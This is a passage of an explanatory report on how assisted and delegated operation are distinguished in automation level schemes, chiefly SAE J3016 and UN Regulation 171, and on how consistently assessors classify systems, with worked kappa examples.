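# Assisted and delegated operation in driving, aviation and clinical software: how the boundary is defined and how consistently it can be assessed

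## What separates assistance from delegation, and how agreement is measured

Cars, aircraft and medical software now do much of the work that drivers, pilots and doctors once did alone, and the rules for them often depend on how person and machine divide that work. In assisted operation, a system supports a person who still decides, acts, or must watch continuously and correct it. In delegated operation, the system performs a task for a time, and nobody has to approve each action or watch continuously. Duties change at the boundary between the two, so a driver who may look away from the road is in a different practical, and often legal, position from one who may not. Standards bodies, regulators and professional associations have each drawn such a boundary, though not always in the same place or by the same test. They usually draw it within a level scheme, an ordered set of categories that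 sorts systems by how much of a task the machine takes over.

### Five questions about one car

A car may steer and set its own speed on a motorway while the driver must watch the road. Whether this counts as assistance or delegation depends on the criterion used.

If the criterion is who acts, the driver has delegated the driving. The car steers, brakes and accelerates, and the driver may not need to use hands or feet for many kilometres.

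Here the driver and the car share authority, the power to make a decision or to override one. The car decides how hard to brake behind a slowing lorry, but the driver chose the destination, switched the system on and can override it by pushing on the wheel or a pedal. An assessor could therefore defend labelling this either assistance or delegation.

One criterion is who monitors, meaning who watches the system and its surroundings in order to intervene at once. In this car the driver does, so by this criterion the car only assists, however long it goes without the driver touching the controls.

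The fallback is whoever or whatever must bring the situation to safety when the system fails or reaches its limits. If the lane markings disappear, for example, the driver has to steer, perhaps without warning. Fallback is a separate role from monitoring, though the two are easy to confuse here because the driver does both. In a car that lets the driver read a book but requires a takeover some seconds after an alarm, the driver is still the fallback but no longer monitors.

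A legislature can make the driver, the manufacturer or the company that runs the fleet legally liable, and can reassign that liability later without any change to the software. Liability therefore cannot be determined by examining the car.

The car is therefore delegated if the test is who acts and assisted if the test is who monitors, and neither classification rests on a mistake about the car. The definitions above use monitoring, so a person who must watch continuously is receiving assistance, regardless of who steers. This is reasonable because watching is work and leaves the driver little freedom to do anything else. But it makes the boundary harder to assess, because an assessor can see who turns the wheel, while the duty to watch is set out in a manual or statute and the driver may not carry it out.

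Research on remotely controlled undersea vehicles in the 1970s distinguished shared control from traded control. In shared control, the person and the computer work on the same task at the same time, as when a steering wheel nudges the driver toward the middle of the lane and the driver can push back. In traded control, one of them does the whole task until the other takes over. *Shared control versus traded control in driving* (de Winter, Petermeijer and Abbink, 2022) applies these terms to cars. They don't correspond exactly to assistance and delegation, because a driver who has traded control of steering and speed to the car on a motorway must still keep watching.

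### Approval, veto and notice

The best-known scale of these possibilities comes from the same undersea research. In *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, Sheridan and Verplank (1978) reviewed how people control distant vehicles and their mechanical arms, and set out ten levels from human control to computer control. The table paraphrases the wording that later authors usually reproduce.

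| Level | What the computer does | What remains for the person |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help | Every decision and action |
| 2 | Lists all the options | Choosing and acting |
| 3 | Cuts the list to a few | Choosing and acting |
| 4 | Recommends one option | Accepting or refusing it, and acting |
| 5 | Carries out its recommendation once the person agrees | Approval |
| 6 | Waits a limited time for an objection, then acts | Veto |
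| 7 | Acts, then always reports | Notice after the event |
| 8 | Acts, and reports on request | Notice for a person who asks |
| 9 | Acts, and reports only when its own program selects the event for reporting | Notice at the computer's discretion |
| 10 | Decides and acts without regard to the person | Nothing |

At level 5, the machine needs the person's approval before it acts, while at level 6 it acts unless the person vetoes it. A person who is asleep, distracted or undecided therefore stops the machine at level 5 but lets it proceed at level 6. At level 7, the person first hears of an action after it has happened.

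The boundary between assistance and delegation depends on the test used. If the test is who decides, the boundary falls between levels 5 and 6, because from level 6 the machine needs nobody's consent. If the test is monitoring, it more plausibly falls between levels 6 and 7, because a person with a short time to object has to be present and attentive when that time begins. The amount of monitoring required depends on how long the person has to object. Ten seconds requires continuous watching, whereas a day requires reading messages now and then, but the scale puts both at level 6.

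In software, the step from approval to veto is easy to miss. Cihon, Stein and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy*, examined AutoGen, an open-source framework for building AI agents, which are programs that carry out chains of actions toward a goal. In one setting, the agent asks for human input after every step. If the developer has also switched on an automatic reply, the agent may continue after a delay; otherwise it waits until someone answers. The automatic reply is enough to move the agent from something like level 5 (approval) to something like level 6 (veto), yet an assessor who checked only for a human in the loop would find one in both cases. Cihon and colleagues also ask whether an agent that seeks approval only after trying several search tools is more autonomous than one that seeks it at every mouse click. The ten levels cannot be used to decide this, because they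 do not specify how large an action a single approval covers.

The wording of the scale has changed. In the usual modern version, level 1 means the computer gives no help. *Discovering the Sweet Spot of Human-Computer Configurations* (2019) describes the lowest levels of the original differently, saying that the human works through to a decision and the computer then carries it out. By that description, a machine that carries out a human's choice belongs at the bottom of the original scale, but it would not fit level 1 of the modern version. Two assessors who both say they are using the 1978 scale may therefore be working from different texts.

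The motorway car fits the ladder badly because the ladder describes separate decisions, each with a before and an after, while steering is a continuous stream of decisions. The car steers without the driver's prior approval, and the driver learns of each correction by feeling the wheel move, which resembles level 7. But the driver can cancel the correction a moment later, which resembles level 6.

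Shneiderman (2020), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, objects to using a single scale on which more automation always means less human control. He puts the two on separate axes and urges designers to aim high on both. This is an improvement for cars, because it separates what the car does from what the driver can still command. It is less useful for writing rules, because the two axes have no natural point at which assistance stops, and a regulator would still have to choose a boundary and defend it. High human control also depends partly on the person, since a driver who has every means of intervening but has stopped paying attention is not actually in control.

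### Four stages, four levels

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, kept the idea of levels of automation but applied it separately to four stages of a task: acquiring information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and acting. Under this model, a machine can do much of the work at one stage and none at another.

A hypothetical chest X-ray program fetches the new scan and the patient's earlier ones unprompted, which is a high level of automation for acquiring information. It marks a shadow and estimates the probability of disease, so analysis is also highly automated. It then recommends a follow-up scan, which is level 4 on the ladder for decisions, but does not book it, which is level 1 for action. No single level describes this program, because each of the four functions has its own. A simple infusion pump has the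 opposite profile. A nurse examines the patient, judges what the patient needs and sets the rate, and the pump delivers the drug for hours.

By the definitions at the start of this section, the pump counts as delegated and the X-ray software as assisted, though most people would say the software does the cleverer job. The nurse has delegated only the delivery of a fluid at a fixed rate and still chooses the drug, so the label means little unless the assessor specifies which task it covers. The stages also add a new source of disagreement, because two assessors who agree about all four may still give the system different overall labels if one goes by the highest stage and the other by the last.

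Parasuraman and colleagues offered their model as a basis for deciding which functions to automate and how far. A designer can work with a separate answer for each of the four stages, but a rule that requires a single answer has to add a further criterion. This is most often monitoring or fallback, and neither is among the four stages. The motorway car acquires information, analyses it, decides and acts at a high level of automation throughout, and so would a car with nobody in the driving seat on the same stretch of road. The difference that matters in safety law is whether a person has to monitor the driving or act as the fallback.

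### Agreement and validity

If a scheme allows this much latitude, assessors may apply it differently. Rater agreement, or inter-rater reliability, is the degree to which independent assessors give the same system the same label. Validity is whether the label describes what it is meant to describe. *Computing Inter-Rater Reliability for Observational Data* (Hallgren, 2012), a tutorial for psychologists, points out that an instrument can have good agreement and poor validity if coders give similar scores but the scores do not represent what they mean to measure.

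This can easily happen with level schemes. Suppose ten assessors read the manual of the motorway car, find the instruction to watch the road, and all write "assisted". Their perfect agreement shows that the manual is clear. But if most owners spend the journey on their phones, the label describes the car's declared purpose, the role for which the maker says it designed the system, and misdescribes the driving. Similarly, assessors in the clinic could unanimously put the software at level 5 because a doctor must approve every recommendation, even though automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, has made the approval a reflex.

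Validity depends more strongly on agreement than the reverse. If two assessors apply the same definition to the same car and put it on opposite sides of the boundary, at least one is wrong, so poor agreement limits how valid the labels can be. This holds only if both use the same criterion. An assessor who goes by who acts and another who goes by who monitors will disagree about the motorway car every time, and more training will not help because they disagree about the criterion itself. A single car that two authorities classify differently shows that disagreement is possible, but not how common it is. Measuring the rate of disagreement requires several raters to apply one scheme to many systems.

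### From percentages to kappa

The simplest measure is percent agreement, the share of systems to which two raters give the same label. Its weakness is that raters can agree by chance. In Hallgren's example, two coders who each randomly label 10% of people depressed and 90% not depressed will agree about 82% of the time.

Kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, removes the luck:

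kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is the agreement expected if each rater assigned labels to systems at random but used each label at their own usual rate. The denominator is the maximum possible agreement beyond chance, and kappa is the fraction of it that the raters achieve. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for agreement equal to chance, and negative for agreement worse than chance.

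Suppose two raters sort 100 systems:

| | Second rater: assisted | Second rater: delegated | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First rater: assisted | 80 | 10 | 90 |
| First rater: delegated | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Total | 85 | 15 | 100 |

They agree on 80 + 5 = 85 of the 100 systems, or 85%. The first rater says "assisted" 90% of the time and the second 85%, so by chance both would say it for 0.90 × 0.85 = 76.5% of systems. Both would say "delegated" for 0.10 × 0.15 = 1.5%. Chance agreement is therefore 78%, and kappa is (0.85 − 0.78) ÷ (1 − 0.78) = 0.07 ÷ 0.22, or about 0.32.

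A value of 0.32 is "fair" on the scale that Landis and Koch proposed in 1977, which gives that label to values from 0.21 to 0.40. Klaus Krippendorff, a specialist in content analysis, set stricter cut-offs. He would discount conclusions below 0.67, draw tentative ones up to 0.80 and draw definite ones only above that. Hallgren reports both sets of cut-offs and notes that researchers dispute the first and often keep results that fail the second. The 0.32 figure is also imprecise, since with 100 systems the usual large-sample formula gives a 95% interval from roughly 0.06 to 0.58.

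Agreement of 85% yields a kappa of only 0.32 because one category is rare. When nearly every system is "assisted", two raters who nearly always say "assisted" will usually agree, whether or not they have looked at the systems. Chance agreement is 78%, and the 15 disagreements use up most of the remaining 22 points. If the systems were evenly divided, with the same 15 disagreements, 42 systems that both raters call assisted and 43 that both call delegated, agreement would still be 85%, but chance agreement would drop to about 50% and kappa would rise to 0.70.

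Someone who labels all 100 systems "assisted" without opening any files will agree with the first rater 90% of the time. This is higher than the careful second rater's 85%, but it gives a kappa of zero.

Statisticians disagree about whether to correct for this. Hallgren calls it the prevalence problem and says that it typically makes kappa "unrepresentatively low". A variant by Byrt, Bishop and Carlin adjusts for it and would give 0.70 in the worked example. But the adjustment is less attractive when the rare category is the one that matters. Of the 100 systems, 20 were called delegated by at least one rater, but only five by both. If a delegated system needs a stricter safety case, these raters would send very different systems to be examined, and 0.32 reflects that disagreement better than 0.70 does. It is sensible to print the whole table so that readers can calculate any of these figures.

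Real ratings also crowd into one category. In Cihon and colleagues' pilot, three raters scored ten agent applications and reached 0.64 overall on Fleiss' kappa, a relative of kappa for more than two raters. They reached only 0.30 on the kinds of action an agent can take, where their agreed scores put eight of the ten applications in the top category. Crowding may not be the whole cause, since developers' custom tools also made that attribute hard to judge. Hallgren describes a related effect on longer scales, restriction of range, in which the same coders using the same instrument will agree less if everything they rate is much alike. An agreement figure therefore depends on the sample as well as the scheme, and a study of only cars near the boundary would find less agreement than one that also included lawnmowers and robotaxis.

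### Ordered levels and more than two raters

Plain kappa treats every disagreement as equally bad. This seems harsh on an ordered scheme, since a rater who says level 2 when a colleague says level 3 is closer than one who says level 5. Weighted kappa, which Cohen introduced in 1968, penalizes larger gaps more. With the common quadratic weights, the penalty is 1 for a gap of one level, 4 for a gap of two and 9 for a gap of three. The statistic is 1 minus the ratio of the observed penalty to the penalty expected by chance. Weighted kappa works for only two raters. For three or more, Hallgren recommends the intraclass correlation, a measure based on shared variance, one form of which gives the same result as quadratic weighting.

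Krippendorff's alpha covers most of these cases with one formula, 1 minus observed disagreement divided by expected disagreement. It allows any number of raters, missing ratings, and either unordered labels or ordered levels, depending on how one defines the distance between two ratings. It estimates chance agreement from the pooled ratings, whereas kappa uses each rater's own distribution of ratings. For the 100 systems above, the difference is trivial and alpha is also about 0.32, so switching statistics does not remove the effect of a rare category.

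Weighted kappa can hide disagreement about a boundary. Suppose two raters sort another 100 systems into four levels, each placing 25 at every level, and the line between assisted and delegated runs between levels 2 and 3. They agree on every system at levels 1 and 4. Of the 50 in the middle, they agree on 20, and for the other 30 one rater says 2 where the other says 3. Quadratic weighted kappa is 0.88, which meets even Krippendorff's standard. If the levels are collapsed into the rule's two categories, the raters agree on 70 systems out of 100, chance would give them 50, and kappa falls to 0.40, because every disagreement, though only one level wide, crossed the line. The driving levels of SAE International, an engineering standards body, also have their boundary between two neighbouring levels. Hallgren advises researchers to compute agreement on a variable in its final form, which is the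 two-way split for a rule that only distinguishes assisted from delegated systems.

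## The SAE driving levels and the boundary between Level 2 and Level 3

Carmakers, regulators and journalists usually describe automated driving by the six levels, numbered 0 to 5, in SAE International's document J3016. SAE first issued it in January 2014, taking most of the scheme from Germany's Federal Highway Research Institute and adding a sixth level at the top. SAE produced the current edition, *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), jointly with the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). That edition classifies Levels 1 and 2 as "driver support" and Levels 3 to 5 as "automated driving", so the boundary between assisted and delegated operation lies between Level 2 and Level 3.

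A level applies to a feature rather than to a whole car. One car might offer Level 1 adaptive cruise control, a Level 2 motorway assistant, a Level 3 traffic-jam feature and Level 4 valet parking. Its level at any moment depends on which feature the driver has switched on. J3016 is voluntary and contains no safety requirements, so a feature can meet the definition of Level 3 and still be dangerous.

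### What counts as driving

SAE International divides what it calls the "dynamic driving task" into six parts: steering, controlling speed, monitoring the surroundings, responding to objects and events, planning manoeuvres, and making the car noticeable with lights, horn or signals. Deciding where and when to travel falls outside the task, so route-planning software doesn't affect a feature's level.

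Object and event detection and response means monitoring the surroundings and responding to them. If a ladder lies in the lane, the driver or the system has to detect it, recognize it as an obstacle, and prepare and carry out a response. A system that mistakes the ladder for a road marking has failed at this part of the driving task, even if it steers perfectly between the lines.

Fallback begins when a failure stops the system from driving, or when the car leaves the conditions the maker designed the feature for. A person performing the fallback may keep driving, while a system brings the car to a "minimal risk condition", meaning a stable stop, for example on the hard shoulder. SAE International treats driving and fallback as separate abilities because a system that drives well in a traffic jam may be unable to reach the roadside when its radar fails.

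A feature's operational design domain is the set of conditions its maker designed it for. These might be motorways in slow traffic and fair weather, or a military base in daylight at no more than 25 mph. Every feature from Level 1 to Level 4 has such limits, and they can matter more than the level. Airport shuttles on enclosed tracks have run at Level 4 for decades, while a Level 3 feature for open roads in bad weather is much harder to build.

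The levels cover only systems that do part of the driving continuously. Automatic emergency braking is Level 0 because it acts only briefly and leaves the driver's role unchanged. Conventional cruise control, which holds a speed without reacting to the car in front, is also Level 0.

### The questions that assign a level

J3016 contains five criteria and a flow diagram for applying them. Carmakers wrote a plainer version in a joint research project under the Crash Avoidance Metrics Partnership (CAMP), whose members included Ford, General Motors, Mercedes-Benz, Nissan, Toyota and Volkswagen. Tellis presented it in *CAMP Automated Vehicle Research (AVR) Project Deliverables* as a chart for "automation designers". An assessor works down the chart's questions and stops at the first answer that gives a level.

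| Question | Answer that stops the search | Level |
|---|---|---|
| Does the feature continuously control steering or speed in response to objects or events? | No | 0 |
| Does it control both? | No | 1 |
| Must the driver supervise it in normal operation? | Yes | 2 |
| Does it rely on the driver to take over when it is not operating normally? | Yes | 3 |
| Does it work only in certain conditions? | Yes | 4 |
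| | No | 5 |

The question about supervision applies only to features that already steer, accelerate and brake, so who steers cannot distinguish Level 2 from Level 3 or from a robotaxi.

The equivalent criterion in J3016 is whether the system performs all of the object and event detection and response. Level 2 features do some of this, since they have to find the lane lines and slow down for the car ahead. But they cannot recognize or handle some events, so the driver has to complete the job by watching for those. At Level 3 the system does all of it within its operational design domain.

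Tellis gives the example of a traffic-jam feature that meets a hazard outside its design domain, such as debris falling from a truck. The steering could be the same at Levels 2, 3 and 4, but the feature has to do more at each level. At Level 2, the driver has to watch for the debris, and the feature does not have to recognize it. At Level 3, the feature has to detect that it is reaching its limits and alert an inattentive driver early enough for the driver to take over. At Level 4, it has to find a safe place to stop without help.

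A Level 3 user has stopped monitoring but must remain what SAE International calls receptive. SAE International compares this to noticing a fire alarm without having watched it. If a front tyre bursts and the car pulls hard to the left, the user should feel it and respond, even if the system raises no alarm. The user is not expected to notice if the glass drops out of a wing mirror.

CAMP asks whether the driver has a duty to supervise, while the criterion in J3016 is the system's share of the driving task. The two usually give the same answer. They could differ if a cautious manufacturer told drivers to supervise a system that could perform the whole task alone. The level would then depend on how J3016 treats the manufacturer's instructions.

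CAMP also assigned one level to all the functions that a driver can engage together, and saw no need to define a "feature". Under that rule, a car with separate Level 1 lane centring and Level 1 cruise control would be Level 2 if the driver can use both at once. An assessor who labels each feature separately, as in one of J3016's examples, would record two Level 1 features. This difference doesn't affect the boundary with Level 3, but it could lower measured agreement across the whole scale.

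### The role the design expects

SAE International defines each role by what the design expects, regardless of what the person or system actually does. A driver who ignores the road with adaptive cruise control engaged still has the role of driver. A Level 3 user who has fallen asleep is still the "fallback-ready user", even though they are no longer ready to take over. A Level 5 feature that meets a road it cannot handle is not automatically reclassified as Level 4.

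The system's design and the manufacturer's instructions to the user together determine the roles. The manufacturer decides the feature's level, operational design domain and proper use. Levels are "assigned, rather than measured", because no practical set of tests could conclusively identify or verify one. According to a note to the flow diagram, the information needed to answer its questions "cannot be empirically derived". Both statements predate 2021, as they appear in SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2018).

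A label that followed drivers' behaviour would be worse in one respect than a declared level, even if the declared level may seem to favour manufacturers. The motorway car would be at Level 2 while its driver watched the road and would rise to Level 3 when the driver picked up a phone. A label can serve as an instruction only if it stays the same when people fail to follow it. The plain-language guide *Driving Automation Definitions* describes a declared level and design domain as the developer's promise to the public about what a feature can do. A regulator or a court can hold a company to a promise more easily than to an average of how its customers behave.

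However, the rule makes the levels less valid as a description of how a vehicle is being operated, most clearly in the case of prototypes. Suppose a company is testing a Level 4 design on public roads with an employee at the wheel who must supervise and intervene. SAE International says it is incorrect to call this Level 2, because the level corresponds to the intended production design. But the employee has to watch continuously, and other road users are relying on the employee to do so, so by the monitoring test the operation is assisted throughout the trial.

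### Two identical cars

Suppose two makers fit the same driving system to the same model of car, producing Car A and Car B. The system behaves identically in both cars, engages only on motorways, and sounds an alarm ten seconds before it hands back control. The manual for Car A tells the driver to watch the road at all times, while the manual for Car B says the driver may look away until the alarm sounds. Under J3016, the feature in Car A is Level 2 and the feature in Car B is Level 3.

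The difference in level may reflect a difference in evidence, since SAE International expects makers to base the level on what they know from design, development and testing. Maker B may have spent two years establishing that the system recognizes stationary lorries at night, while Maker A has no such evidence and wants a human to watch for them. Or both may have the same evidence, and Maker A may prefer to leave the responsibility with the driver. Someone who tested both cars on a track without seeing the makers' paperwork could not tell which explanation was true.

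Such a tester could still learn a good deal.

| Observation | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The feature steers and controls speed continuously | The feature is above Level 1 | Whether the driver must supervise |
| It engages outside its stated conditions | Evidence against Level 3 or 4, since features at those levels should prevent this | Whether this is the design or a defect |
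| After a takeover request, it stops driving at once | Evidence against Level 3, which should allow at least several seconds | Whether this is the design or a defect |
| It fails to respond to an obstacle | Detection was incomplete on this occasion | Whether the maker designed it to be complete |
| It misses nothing in a long test | Misses are rare in those conditions | Whether the driver must supervise |

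The criteria in J3016 set minimum capabilities for each level, and a Level 2 feature may exceed them. Failures can therefore count against a claim of Level 3, but good driving cannot show that a declared Level 2 feature is really Level 3.

A longer test would be of limited help. If misses occur at a steady rate and the tester sees none in 10,000 kilometres, the tester can be 95% confident only that they occur less than about once every 3,300 kilometres. A system that misses one hazard every 100,000 kilometres would pass the same test about nine times in ten. J3016 also gives no miss rate at which detection counts as complete, so knowing the exact rate would still not determine the level.

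The carmakers encountered this problem when they tried to develop objective tests. According to Tellis, they proposed methods for Level 2 only, partly because no designs for higher levels were public and partly because the possible tests for them were "virtually unlimited". Even at Level 2, the procedure began with the manufacturer stating the automation level in a document. The tests then assessed whether a driver could take over when the system met a hazard it could not manage, which is useful to know but assumes the level has already been established.

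Assessors who read both manuals would probably agree on the level of each car, but those who only drove the cars would have no grounds for giving them different levels. A kappa for J3016 would therefore depend heavily on whether the raters had seen the maker's declaration. Neither J3016 nor the CAMP slides report a trial in which several people independently classified the same features, so this account of consistency at the boundary rests on reasoning from the text rather than measured agreement.

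Researchers could also dispute the choice of statistic. SAE International describes its levels as nominal rather than ordinal because a higher number does not imply a better or more sophisticated system, and this would rule out a weighted kappa. This is a fair point about quality, but each step from Level 0 to Level 4 transfers another part of the driving task to the system, so a researcher could defend treating the levels as ordered. Grouping the levels into two categories, Level 2 and below and Level 3 and above, avoids the question.

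Anecdotal evidence suggests that even informed people can confuse Level 2 with Level 3. After the 2021 revision, Brooke and Visnic, two editors at SAE's magazine group, interviewed Barbara Wendling, who chaired the J3016 committee. They asked about Super Cruise, a hands-free motorway system from General Motors, and suggested that its driver was the fallback-ready user, a role that exists only at Level 3. Wendling replied that Super Cruise is Level 2, because it does not complete object and event detection and response and does not guarantee a warning when something goes wrong. This evidence is limited, since it comes from one interview question and the editors may have been inviting the correction.

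### "Level 2+" and the committee's reply

Some suppliers sell systems as "Level 2+" or "Level 2-Plus", meaning they are more capable than ordinary Level 2 but fall short of Level 3. J3016 does not allow these labels or fractional levels such as 2.5. Wendling told Brooke and Visnic, "There are no in-betweens!" A feature is driver support if the person in the driver's seat has to keep paying attention because the system sometimes makes mistakes, however rare they are.

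This seems right as an account of the driver's duty. Even if a system improves gradually, the duty to watch changes all at once, because the driver doesn't know in advance which hazards the system will miss. If it handles 99 hazards out of 100, the driver still has to watch for all 100. A system that could reliably signal when watching was unnecessary would be offering a Level 3 feature for those stretches of road and a Level 2 feature for the rest, and J3016 already allows one car to have both.

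But Level 2 covers a wide range of products, and the reply doesn't help a buyer compare them. One Level 2 car may require hands on the wheel and check for them with a steering sensor. Super Cruise allows the driver to let go and uses a camera to check that the driver is facing the road. These cars are very different to use day to day. The term "Level 2+" is a crude attempt to express that difference, but it hints at a step toward Level 3 even though the driver's duty to watch the road is unchanged.

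Wendling also expects liability and competitors to restrain companies that exaggerate. This is plausible for a carmaker that promises Level 3 and delivers Level 2. It is less convincing for "Level 2+", because the label lets a company benefit from suggesting that drivers may look away, without promising it or taking on the obligation that would follow.

She defends J3016 more broadly as a convention that "could be other than it is" but is comprehensive and internally coherent. This answers critics who say the categories overlap or leave gaps. It does not show that the convention divides driving in the way most useful to a driver, or that a feature at a given level is safe.

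### Koopman's objections to Levels 2 and 3

Philip Koopman, who has worked on autonomous vehicle safety at Carnegie Mellon University for more than 25 years, argues in *Defining Safe Level 2 & Level 3 Vehicles* (2021) that a car that does only the minimum for either level is unlikely to be safe in practice.

Koopman objects that Level 2 depends on continuous vigilance, and that people are bad at supervising automation. They get worse as the automation improves, because it gives them less to do. Yet J3016 does not require the car to monitor the driver. Koopman would require effective monitoring, but would not specify eye tracking or any other technology until there is better evidence from the road. Wendling says that every Level 2 system on the market has some form of driver monitoring, though she concedes that drivers defeated Tesla's steering-wheel sensor by hanging a weight on the wheel.

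At Level 3, Koopman is most concerned about failures of the vehicle itself. When the driving system fails, it must warn the user and keep driving for at least several seconds. When another part of the car fails in a way the standard calls "evident", the user may get no warning and no extra time to take over. A failure that is evident to an engineer may not be evident to the user. Koopman has seen drivers carry on with smoke pouring from the engine or a completely flat tyre, and a user absorbed in a film would be no more likely to react. If a wheel comes off in fast, dense traffic, even a user who feels the thump will probably hit the nearest car before regaining control.

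Wendling's account of Level 3 seems to answer this only in part. She says that the vehicle must manage all safety-critical and time-critical situations before it hands over, and that German law already requires this. J3016, however, counts urgent responses to events on the road as part of the driving system's normal operation but leaves a burst tyre to the user, even though few driving situations are more urgent. Her answer therefore covers a child running into the road but not the mechanical failures that worry Koopman, unless a manufacturer or a legislature adds to the standard.

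Koopman offers several remedies. A maker could monitor Level 3 users closely enough to keep them ready, although this is harder than at Level 2 because users have even less to do. It could restrict the feature to conditions in which stopping in the lane is acceptably safe, and have the car detect every relevant failure and at least stop in its lane. Or it could make the car capable of reaching a minimal risk condition whatever goes wrong, but then the feature would be Level 4 by definition.

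A car that stops in its lane after the user fails to respond can still be classed as Level 3 only because SAE International calls such a stop a "failure mitigation strategy" and does not count it as fallback. Koopman describes this distinction as splitting hairs. Two cars that both stop in their lane when the user is asleep can therefore be at different levels, Level 3 if the maker regards the stop as mitigation and Level 4 if the maker regards it as the fallback. J3016 separates them by whether the system can always achieve the fallback on its own when necessary, which an outside tester would again struggle to establish.

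Koopman's argument is a reason not to treat "Level 3" as sufficient evidence that a driver may safely look away. It does not make J3016 inconsistent, and he acknowledges that J3016 does not claim to be a safety standard. The argument also does not change the boundary between Level 2 and Level 3, since a Level 3 user who must react to a burst tyre still does not have to watch the road.

### What changed in 2021

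The 2021 revision kept the boundary between Levels 2 and 3 and the rule about design intent. Its main clarifications concern Levels 3 and 4. In the 2018 edition, a feature at Level 3, 4 or 5 could issue a "request to intervene". The 2021 edition reserves the term for Level 3, where safety depends on the user's response. A Level 4 feature may still ask its passenger to drive, for instance because the motorway is ending, and its alert might sound the same as a Level 3 request. However, the feature will stop the vehicle safely if the passenger is asleep.

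The revision also covers people who drive or assist a vehicle remotely. Under the 2018 version, a vehicle designed to run without any driver on board had to be Level 4 or 5. It can now be Level 3 if a remote user is ready to perform the fallback. A remote driver steers and brakes in real time, whereas a remote assistant gives the vehicle information or advice but does not drive it.

Wendling illustrates this with a driverless vehicle stuck behind a double-parked car, which it can pass only by crossing a double yellow line. She says the vehicle is Level 3 if someone in the operations centre steers it round with a joystick, and Level 4 if that person sends instructions and the vehicle carries them out.

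J3016 makes the first answer less certain. In one of its examples, a Level 4 delivery vehicle breaks down, parks itself at the roadside and then needs a remote driver to return it to its yard. It remains Level 4 because it had already reached a safe stop. The vehicle behind the double-parked car has presumably stopped too, and under J3016 a stop in the current lane can be a minimal risk condition. An assessor could distinguish the cases on the grounds that the delivery vehicle had broken down, while the other vehicle relies on a person for an ordinary traffic problem. But assessors would have to supply that reasoning themselves, and some might not.

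In March 2026, SAE International listed the April 2021 text and named no successor. ISO publishes the same document as *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* (2021). In May 2026, ISO listed this edition as "to be revised" and gave October 2025 as the completion date for that stage. In July 2026, ISO still listed it as the published edition. A new edition seems likely, but the listings give no date for it.

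### Hands, eyes and the driver's seat

A more radical criticism is that the levels are defined from the wrong point of view. Koopman (2021), in *A Driver-Centric User's Guide to Vehicle Automation Modes*, attributes much of the public confusion about them to their engineering perspective. Wendling largely concedes this, describing J3016 as an engineering document not really aimed at the general public.

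Classifying features by what the driver must physically do is the obvious alternative, but it gives mixed results when applied to Super Cruise and examples from J3016.

| Feature | Hands on the wheel? | Must watch? | In the driver's seat? | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Super Cruise on a motorway | No | Yes | Yes | 2 |
| Parking by key fob from outside the car | No | Yes | No | 2 |
| Traffic-jam feature that hands back control | No | No | Yes | 3 |
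| Motorway feature that can always stop safely | No | No | Yes | 4 |

An assessor can learn almost nothing about the boundary from whether the driver's hands are free, because they are free in every row. Whether someone is in the driver's seat can be misleading. The key-fob example is Level 2, even though the driver is standing on the pavement, holding down a button and releasing it if a dog runs behind the car. In the Level 4 car, a person sitting behind the wheel is a passenger.

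Watching matches the boundary much better, and it is easier to explain than object and event detection and response. It is also practical, since a camera can record where a driver is looking. But where a driver looks does not fully show whether they are monitoring. Drivers can glance at the radio or a road sign and still be monitoring, as J3016 recognizes, and a daydreaming driver can stare straight ahead and miss a lorry. The camera also cannot show where the driver is supposed to look, so classifying Car A and Car B would still require their manuals.

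*Driving Automation Definitions* keeps the SAE levels but explains them from the user's side, so that anyone who is expected to pay attention is still driving. It also distinguishes Level 3 from Level 4 by why the user might have to take over. At Level 3, the user may have to drive to maintain safety, while at Level 4 the only reason is to reach the destination, so ignoring the prompt delays the trip rather than causing a crash. This explanation seems clearer than a level number.

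Koopman goes further and proposes "vehicle automation modes", divided by who is responsible for driving, for driving safety and for other safety matters. *We're Using the Wrong Tools to Educate Drivers About Vehicle Automation* (Koopman, 2021) sets a demanding test for any consumer scheme: a single picture should make a feature's powers and limits obvious. The SAE committee tried to produce such a picture and, according to Wendling, could find no correct way to draw object and event detection and response. A picture can show hands leaving a steering wheel, but the boundary depends on whether the driver has a duty to notice things, and a driver with that duty may look just like one without it. Koopman's modes state the duty more directly, but somebody still has to declare who holds it.

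## How UN regulations and British law test for self-driving

J3016 lets a feature's maker decide its level, which is of limited use to an authority that has to decide whether a car may go on sale. Lawmakers have responded by attaching conditions to the role a maker claims for a feature. Under a 1958 agreement, an authority in one country approves a type of vehicle against common UN regulations, and other countries that apply the same regulation recognize the approval. Regulation 171 covers driver control assistance systems, which steer and control speed while the driver watches the road. Regulation 157 covers automated lane keeping systems, which drive on motorways and let the driver stop watching the road. The maker still chooses which approval to seek, but both approvals have requirements that an inspector can check, some of them by timing.

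### Regulation 171 and the driver's attention

*UN Regulation No 171* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2024) classes driver control assistance systems as SAE Level 2. The driver stays responsible for the car and must constantly monitor the road and the system. Unlike J3016, the regulation also requires the car to check that the driver is doing so, as Koopman wanted.

The car has to monitor the driver's hands and eyes. A driver is "motorically" disengaged when their hands have left the wheel, and visually disengaged when their gaze, or in some cases their head, points away from every area relevant to driving at that moment. The maker specifies those areas but is not allowed to include the dashboard.

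Above 10 km/h, the car must warn a driver within 5 seconds of their looking away. If they keep looking away, it must give a stronger warning with sound or vibration by 8 seconds, tell them to take direct control by 13 seconds, and begin bringing itself to a safe stop by 18 seconds. A car travelling at 120 km/h covers 600 metres in 18 seconds.

The limits for taking hands off the wheel are looser. The first request comes after 5 seconds, or 10 if the system can confirm that the driver's eyes are on the road. If each later step takes the maximum time allowed, the car begins to stop after 25 or 30 seconds. If the driver's inattention triggers more than one such stop, the system must stay unavailable until the car is next started.

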